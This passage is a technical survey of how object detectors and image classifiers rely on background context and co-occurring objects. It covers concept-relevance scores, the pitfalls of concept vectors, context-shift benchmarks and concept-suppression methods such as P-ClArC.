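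In a late layer of YOLOv6 with 512 channels, several background channels were found to contribute to "person". Judging by the images in which they were most relevant, these channels correspond to kites, horses, beaches, and surfboards in splashing water. Each channel's mean relevance is reported next to its context score, because a channel can draw entirely on the background and still contribute very little.

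Each context score applies to one channel and one class. One channel in this layer responds to a wavy texture, which appears in blankets on beds, feathers of birds and water around boats. This texture is part of the object for "bird" but part of the background for "boat". A tester therefore can't make a single list of background channels to switch off for all classes.

The score probably understates how much detectors use context, because a rectangular box also encloses some of the object's surroundings. Relevance on the sand between a person's legs, or on the part of a surfboard under their feet that falls inside the box, counts as belonging to the person. The score also leaves out negative relevance, so it can't show which surroundings count against a class.

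To check the score, Dreyer and colleagues altered the background behind the objects and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. If R is the relevance before the change and R′ the relevance after it, the *background sensitivity* is the average of

|R − R′| / max(|R|, |R′|).

For example, a fall from 4 to 1 gives 0.75. They used 60 random detections and four fills: grey, a random colour, coloured noise and greyscale noise. Each fill either replaced the background or was blended with it at half strength. They then compared the sensitivities with context scores for the 50 most relevant channels of a class, in three layers of each network.

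The table shows how well the two measures agreed when the context score was computed from each of three maps. The last column gives the root mean square difference between the measures, pooled across the two detectors and two segmentation networks. Lower values mean closer agreement.

| Map behind the context score | Correlation, YOLOv5 | Correlation, YOLOv6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP relevance, traced to the pixels | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
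| Relevance in the layer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation in the layer | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Correlations of 0.80 and 0.71 are good but leave considerable scatter. Activation ranks the channels almost as well as relevance does in YOLOv6, but it greatly overestimates how much context they use, because a channel can be active on objects that are irrelevant to the detection.

The agreement between background sensitivity and the context score shows that the context score is a fair guide to where a channel gets its evidence. Because background sensitivity measures the change in a channel's relevance, not in the class score, the agreement doesn't show that the detector would miss the person without the background. Dreyer and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence separately in a few pairs, such as frisbees and dogs, by changing the image or the network.

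### Is the association in the vector or in the detector?

Unlike context scores for single channels, glCA's vectors depend on labelled examples of a concept, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. If most photographs of surfboards also show people, a "surfboard" vector may partly encode people. If it does, relevance for "person" will lie along the vector even if the detector ignores surfboards, and the tester will mistake a flaw in the vector for a flaw in the detector.

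Suppose a layer has one channel for surfboards and one for people, and each has the value 1 in the single cell that shows its object. The score for "person" depends only on the person channel. The tester computes a pattern CAV from surfboard images and random images. A person appears in 97 per cent of the surfboard images and 20 per cent of the random ones. The difference of means gives the surfboard channel a weight of 1 and the person channel 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77.

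For a picture of a surfer, the virtual-layer formula then gives "surfboard" a relevance of 0.77² / (1² + 0.77²) = 0.37. Surfboards appear to supply 37 per cent of the evidence for "person", although the detector doesn't use them. If 97 per cent of the negative images also showed people, the second weight would be zero, and the relevance of "surfboard" would correctly be zero.

All of the false relevance in this example falls on the person and none on the board. This supports the heatmaps of Motzkus and colleagues, which mark the accompanying objects. They also trained their Net2Vec vectors on masks, which penalises responses to people outside the surfboard's outline. The circularity problem is therefore more serious for concept shares and TCAV scores than for these heatmaps. The masks don't remove the problem completely, since a coarse cell at the edge of the board may also contain the surfer's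 feet.

In a classifier studied by Nicolson and colleagues, "red" falsely appeared to support the class "striped triangles". The effect disappeared when they trained a network on images in which colour and shape were independent. Only "stripes" and "triangle" then had high TCAV scores across several layers.

The most direct remedy is to choose negative examples that contain the class. For "surfboard", these would be photographs of people without surfboards, preferably on beaches and in the water, so that the vector doesn't end up representing "sea" instead. Photographs of surfboards without people would help as positive examples. If the relevance of "surfboard" for "person" stays about the same with the new vector, the association is more likely to be in the detector, but if the relevance disappears, the original vector probably caused it.

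A tester can also apply the vector to people in pictures with no surfboard. If concept relevance on these people is substantial, the vector may encode something about people or their pose.

Another check starts LRP from the concept vector instead of the class score. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses v · a, the dot product of the concept vector and the activations, as the starting relevance and traces it back to the pixels. The resulting map shows what the vector responds to, whatever class the network predicts. If the map for "surfboard" covers the surfer as well as the board, the vector mixes the two concepts.

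They tested this on an image classifier trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the pictures with blond hair and 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10 per cent of the rest. The map for the ordinary "timestamp" vector marked the box as well as the timestamp. This happened because of how the example images were chosen, so anyone who used this vector to measure reliance on timestamps would have included some of the effect of boxes.

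To separate such vectors, Erogullari and colleagues train them together and add a penalty for every pair that is not perpendicular:

loss = error of the pattern CAVs + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so the entries of CCᵀ are their cosine similarities. I is the identity matrix, and α sets the strength of the penalty. After this training, the "timestamp" map concentrated on the timestamp. The vectors still distinguished images with and without their concepts nearly as well as before, although a very large α made them much worse at this.

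One could make a detector's "surfboard" vector perpendicular to its "person" vector and measure the relevance again. Any relevance that remains can't come from the direction the two vectors shared. If the relevance disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the detector may really represent surfboards and people along overlapping directions. Making the vectors perpendicular would then remove part of a real association. Better negative examples avoid this problem because they change the evidence about the concept without fixing the angle between the vectors in advance.

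### Searches in image classifiers

Recent studies of image classifiers have looked for associations without starting from a labelled concept vector. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16 and ResNet50 on the 20 most common labels in COCO to list the objects in an image without drawing boxes around them. They then used CRP and another method, CRAFT, to show which image regions contributed to each label.

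The regions for "tennis racket" in VGG16 were full of people. The network may use players to recognise rackets, but a racket is also thin and usually in someone's hand, so almost any crop around one will include part of a person. The network could learn such links from the labels in the training data, where 91 per cent of images with a backpack also show a person, while only 8 per cent of images with a person show a backpack. Similarly, nearly all surfboards appear with a person, but few people appear with a surfboard.

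A second dataset, recorded for driverless trains, gave a clearer example of scenery influencing classification. A ResNet50 classifier reached 95.9 per cent accuracy on it but, according to its explanations, relied heavily on platforms and staircases to identify the class "person". People in these images regularly appear near both, and the dataset has no labels for either. Measuring accuracy on similar images would not have exposed the problem, because those images also contain platforms.

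Amjad and colleagues also compared a well-trained and a poorly trained version of each network. In the well-trained ResNet50, the concepts for "person" overlapped less with those of other labels, and the network confused "person" with other labels less often. Two versions each of only two networks are weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers also decided themselves which concepts properly belonged to a class.

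Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, automated the search in vision transformers used as classifiers. They trained a second network to break the transformer's activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive for any given image. The weights of this second network show how strongly each feature feeds into later ones. Chen and colleagues compare the strength of each connection with how often the two features are active in the same image:

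| Connection to the class | Active together | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Rarely | Spurious |
| Strong | Often | Causal |
| Weak | Often | Non-discriminative |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the search marked "graffiti" as spurious for "freight car" and "bird feeder" as spurious for "hummingbird". Earlier research had found the same two associations through human inspection.

The connections seem to matter to the predictions. For 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly connected features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent, whereas replacing ten random features did not reduce it. In another test, on birds, they switched off features linked to the background. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land, the hardest group, rose from 48 to 71 per cent, while accuracy on landbirds in their usual setting fell from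 98 to 95 per cent.

The labels are less reliable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs don't fully capture causal relations, and the rule treats a feature as spurious only if it rarely accompanies the class. If a network relied on people to recognise surfboards, the connection would be strong and the two features would nearly always be active together, so the rule would label "person" as causal. The rule can flag an unusual clue such as graffiti as spurious, but it would not flag an accompanying object that appears in 97 per cent of the photographs.

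## Checking associations by changing the image or the network

Relevance divides up the score a detector gave to one image, but it doesn't show what the score would have been without the concept, because other evidence may make up for the loss. In the earlier example with three neurons, switching off the wheel neuron lowered the score for "car" by 4.5, while the neuron's relevance ranged from 3.5 to 6.5 depending on the LRP rule.

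Relevance can also stay nearly the same while dependence changes, so looking only at relevance can make successful retraining seem to have failed. Pahde and colleagues retrained a ResNet18 classifier of skin lesions to rely less on timestamps. Its accuracy on images with timestamps rose by 19 points, but the share of relevance on the timestamps fell only from 30 to 28 per cent.

An *intervention* tests more directly whether the detector depends on a concept. The tester removes the concept from the image or from the activations, then checks whether the detector still finds the object.

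### Frisbees and dogs

Dreyer and colleagues noticed that channels for dogs were relevant when YOLOv6 detected a frisbee. They painted the dog out of the photograph, and the detector then missed the frisbee. This single example shows that such a dependence can occur, but not how common it is.

They also left the photographs unchanged and set three dog channels, out of 512 channels in a late layer, to zero one after another. The raw class score for "frisbee" fell by about 6 per cent in pictures with a dog and hardly changed in pictures without one, which suggests that the channels contribute to "frisbee" only when a dog is present.

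A drop of 6 per cent is small. It would lower a raw score of 3 to 2.82, which reduces the confidence from 95.3 to 94.4 per cent. Switching off these three channels would therefore rarely make the detector miss a frisbee that it had found with high confidence. Painting out the dog had a larger effect in the one picture shown, perhaps because it removed the dog's contribution through all channels and layers. The edit may also have changed the pixels around the frisbee.

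### Surfboards and people

In the same test on surfboards and people, switching off channels for people lowered the score for "surfboard" more than switching off channels for surfboards lowered the score for "person". In four pictures, setting three of the channels for people to zero made the detector miss a surfboard it had found before.

Dreyer and colleagues had expected this, because 97 per cent of surfboards in the training data appear with a person but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard. These percentages don't obviously explain the result, though, because the two objects can still be equally informative about each other. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 photographs show people, 250 of these also show a surfboard, and another 8 show a surfboard alone. A person in the picture then raises the odds of a surfboard about 33-fold, and a surfboard raises the odds of a person by the same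 factor.

The difference probably arises in training because nearly every surfboard appears with a person, which gives the network an extra clue and little need to recognise boards on their own, while most people appear without a surfboard and in many different settings, so the network has to learn other evidence for "person". But the three person channels may also hold more of what the layer encodes about people than the three surfboard channels hold about surfboards, which would produce the same imbalance.

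### Newer detectors on new backgrounds

Detectors newer than YOLOv6 (2022) also depend on context. In ContextShift, a benchmark from Zlotnikov and colleagues, putting single objects on new backgrounds raised the number of missed objects by 152 per cent in D-FINE and 184 per cent in RF-DETR, two recent transformer detectors. These figures are relative, so a rise of 184 per cent could mean going from 5 to 14 missed objects in every 100, or from 20 to 57.

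The detectors mostly missed objects rather than misclassifying them. All five detectors in the benchmark made fewer detections, by 31 to 44 per cent, and fewer false detections. Average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, only partly reflects the missed objects. YOLO26 kept about 93 per cent of its average precision while missing more than twice as many objects.

A detector can miss an object because no raw box fits it or because the box that fits has too little confidence. To separate these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked at all raw boxes, regardless of confidence, and counted an object as having a candidate if some box overlapped it by at least 0.5. They compared confidence only for objects that had a candidate both before and after the change.

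On both the least and the most compatible backgrounds, the number of objects with a candidate box fell much more than average confidence did. On the most compatible backgrounds, 9.9 per cent fewer objects had a candidate box, while average confidence fell by 0.6 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. The confidence figures may understate the loss because they leave out objects that lost their box, which may have been the hardest to recognise.

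The benchmark also includes milder changes. Replacing the background with a plain colour increased misses by an average of 13 per cent, and replacing it with blurry noise by 32 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with those for natural backgrounds, because these versions kept all the objects in a picture, including any usual neighbours. Shrinking an object within its original scene doubled the misses, but this is weak evidence about context because a smaller object also shows less detail.

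Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO model on COCO plus about 11,000 pictures in which they had swapped the background or moved, turned or resized an object. Depending on the mix of training images, the model missed 9 to 21 per cent fewer objects in unaltered test photographs, and its average precision rose by 1.1 to 2.6 per cent.

### Objects without their usual neighbours

ContextShift changes the whole background, whereas *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changes which other objects appear in the scene. It uses the same kind of association score, NPMI, but for pairs of objects. In COCO's training images, a toaster tends to appear with a microwave, seldom appears with a car, and never appears with a giraffe.

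For each class, one study compared COCO photographs in which the object has typical neighbours with photographs in which it has atypical ones. Co-DINO, a transformer detector, scored 9.5 points lower in average precision on the atypical photographs. A version with a larger backbone scored 5.4 points lower, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, scored 6.3 points lower. The photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the object being smaller or partly hidden in the atypical ones.

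To control for this, Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated scenes. Each scene has a main object and up to five others, which are either all typical or all atypical. An image generator drew the scenes from captions, and a segmentation model located the objects. Other models then checked for objects that the captions didn't mention. Fewer than half the generated scenes passed all the checks.

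With no neighbours, the typical and atypical scenes differed only in their background, and Co-DINO scored 90.8 on the typical scenes and 87.9 on the atypical ones. With four neighbours, the scores fell to 85.5 and 77.3, so adding atypical objects lowered the score twice as much as adding typical ones. The average gap between typical and atypical scenes was 2.4 points for Grounding DINO and 6.3 for Co-DINO. This comparison may favour Grounding DINO, because it was also used in selecting which scenes to keep.

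Badly drawn objects don't seem to explain the gaps. People shown an early version of the benchmark named the main object in 98.3 per cent of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3 per cent of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. A classifier identified it in 98 per cent of the first kind of scene and 67 per cent of the second. Gairola and colleagues did not report this comparison for a detector.

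They also tried to reduce the dependence through training. *Copy-paste* training adds cut-out objects to photographs, usually choosing them without regard to what is already there. Their variant, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), prefers objects that rarely appear with the largest object in the picture:

probability of pasting object j next to object a ∝ exp(3.5 · (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2).

An object with an NPMI of −0.5 is therefore almost six times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.5. The table gives results for Co-DINO. X-Paste is a version of copy-paste that includes generated objects, and Mosaic stitches several training images together.

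| Training | Average precision on COCO | Gap on COCO | Gap on STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Copy-paste | 52.1 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Copy-paste with AAS | 52.9 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| X-Paste | 50.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| X-Paste with AAS | 51.4 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Mosaic | 45.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

On real photographs, AAS hardly narrowed the gap. Mosaic narrowed it the most, but only by making the detector worse on both kinds of photograph. AAS brought a much larger improvement on STRANGE-Bench, although ordinary pasting accounts for most of it. AAS training also included new scenes made with the same generator as the benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the images' style.

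Both benchmarks confirm that older and newer detectors of several designs depend on context, but neither measures what happens inside the network. If a detector misses a frisbee next to a toaster, the result doesn't show whether the absence of a dog or the presence of the toaster caused the error.

### Editing images and editing activations

The interventions differ in what they hold fixed and in how they can mislead:

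| Intervention | What stays the same | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Painting out an object | The network and, ideally, the rest of the picture | The fill may look unnatural or damage the edges of nearby objects |
| Replacing the background | The network and the object's own pixels | Many features of the scene change at once |
| Setting channels to zero | The image, the earlier layers and the layer's other channels | Other channels may still carry the concept, and the chosen ones may serve other concepts |
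| Removing a concept vector | The image, the earlier layers and all activity perpendicular to the vector | The vector may include other concepts, and the result may be unlike any normal activations |

Editing the image affects the whole detector, including the box coordinates and the filtering, so it is the better test of whether a detection depends on the dog. However, it doesn't show where in the network the dependence lies. Editing a layer's activations does show this, but it can underestimate the dependence because shortcut connections may carry information about the dog around that layer.

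*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) illustrates the problem of abnormal activations with a tiny network that compresses colours into four numbers and reconstructs them. Training tied "red" to one of the four directions and kept every set of activations at length 1. Removing the "red" direction from pure red leaves activations near zero, which the rest of the network never normally receives. The researchers expected the network to output a default colour such as middle grey, and the measured errors were consistent with this. If a detector's score falls after an edit, part of the fall may likewise come from abnormal activations rather than the missing concept.

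Using both kinds of edit on the same pictures helps distinguish these explanations. If painting out the dog lowers the frisbee score but removing the "dog" vector doesn't, the vector or the layer probably misses some of the evidence. If only removing the vector lowers the score, the vector probably represents more than dogs. Painting out a patch of grass of the same size, or removing a random vector, would show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.

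### Suppressing an unwanted concept

A tester who has found an unwanted association can also try to switch it off permanently. P-ClArC, a method for image classifiers, inserts a step after one layer that sets the amount of a concept to the same value for every image:

a′ = a − v · (v · a − v · z).

Here v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the concept. In the earlier example with a = (2, 1, 0.5) and v = (0.8, 0, 0.6), v · a was 1.9. If v · z is 1.1, the method subtracts (1.9 − 1.1)v = 0.8v from a and leaves (1.36, 1, 0.02). Removing the whole component, 1.9v, would make the third activation negative.

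*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes the method intuitively as subtracting a concept from the activations instead of removing it from the image. The two are equivalent only if v represents nothing but the concept. In that case, images without the concept should all have about the same value of v · a, so the subtraction would barely change their activations.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues found in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) that real classifiers don't meet this condition. In a skin lesion classifier, the vector for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. They therefore tested a conditional version that suppresses a concept only when the classifier predicts a class associated with it. The table shows percentage accuracy on images without artefacts and on images with an added reflection.

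| Classifier | Test images | No suppression | Always | Only for associated classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No artefact | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 |
| ResNet18 | Added reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 |
| VGG16 | No artefact | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 |
| VGG16 | Added reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No artefact | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Added reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 |

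Constant suppression lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points and improved accuracy on images with reflections only for VGG16. Conditional suppression improved it for all three networks and lowered accuracy on clean images much less. The loss on clean images can grow with the number of concepts suppressed. In a ResNet18 trained on artificial birds, suppressing ten background objects at once reduced accuracy on clean images from 93.3 to 3.6 per cent, while conditional suppression kept it at 93.3.

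Better vectors should also reduce the damage. Bareeva and colleagues compared vectors with the change in activations caused by adding an artefact to an image. For a green box in the bird pictures, the pattern CAV from ordinary examples had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with this change, and the one from pairs of images with and without the box had 0.82. The classifier CAVs reached at most 0.10. For a detector, one could make such pairs by painting dogs out of photographs.

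Results are better when the classifier can adapt to the suppression. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retrained the later layers of ResNet-18 classifiers after adding the P-ClArC step. They averaged accuracy over four groups of images, so that cases without the usual association counted as much as the common ones. This average rose in all nine tests, by 0.9 to 27.5 points. It rose least where gender was associated with blond hair, probably because gender involves many visual features and one direction can't capture them all.

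Retraining with a penalty for sensitivity to the concept vector did better than P-ClArC in eight of the nine tests. The most consistent method generated altered images in which only the misleading feature had changed and added them to the training data, without using concept vectors.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a classifier's activations for directions linked to bias, without needing labelled examples. It then suppresses those directions and restores the activations to their original length. For blond hair, it found a direction related to the shape and length of the hair, which only partly overlapped with gender. Suppressing a direction can therefore change a classifier's behaviour without removing the concept the tester had in mind.

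No published study appears to have suppressed a concept vector in a detector. Dreyer and colleagues came closest when they set channels to zero, but they did this to diagnose associations, not to repair the detector.

Detectors add a difficulty because they use one set of activations for all the boxes in an image. Suppressing "person" might make the detector rely less on people to find surfboards, but it would also make people in the same image harder to detect. One could run the later layers twice, taking the person detections from the normal run and the surfboard detections from the run with "person" suppressed. A trial would have to measure whether the detector then finds more surfboards in images without people, and how many it no longer finds in images with people.
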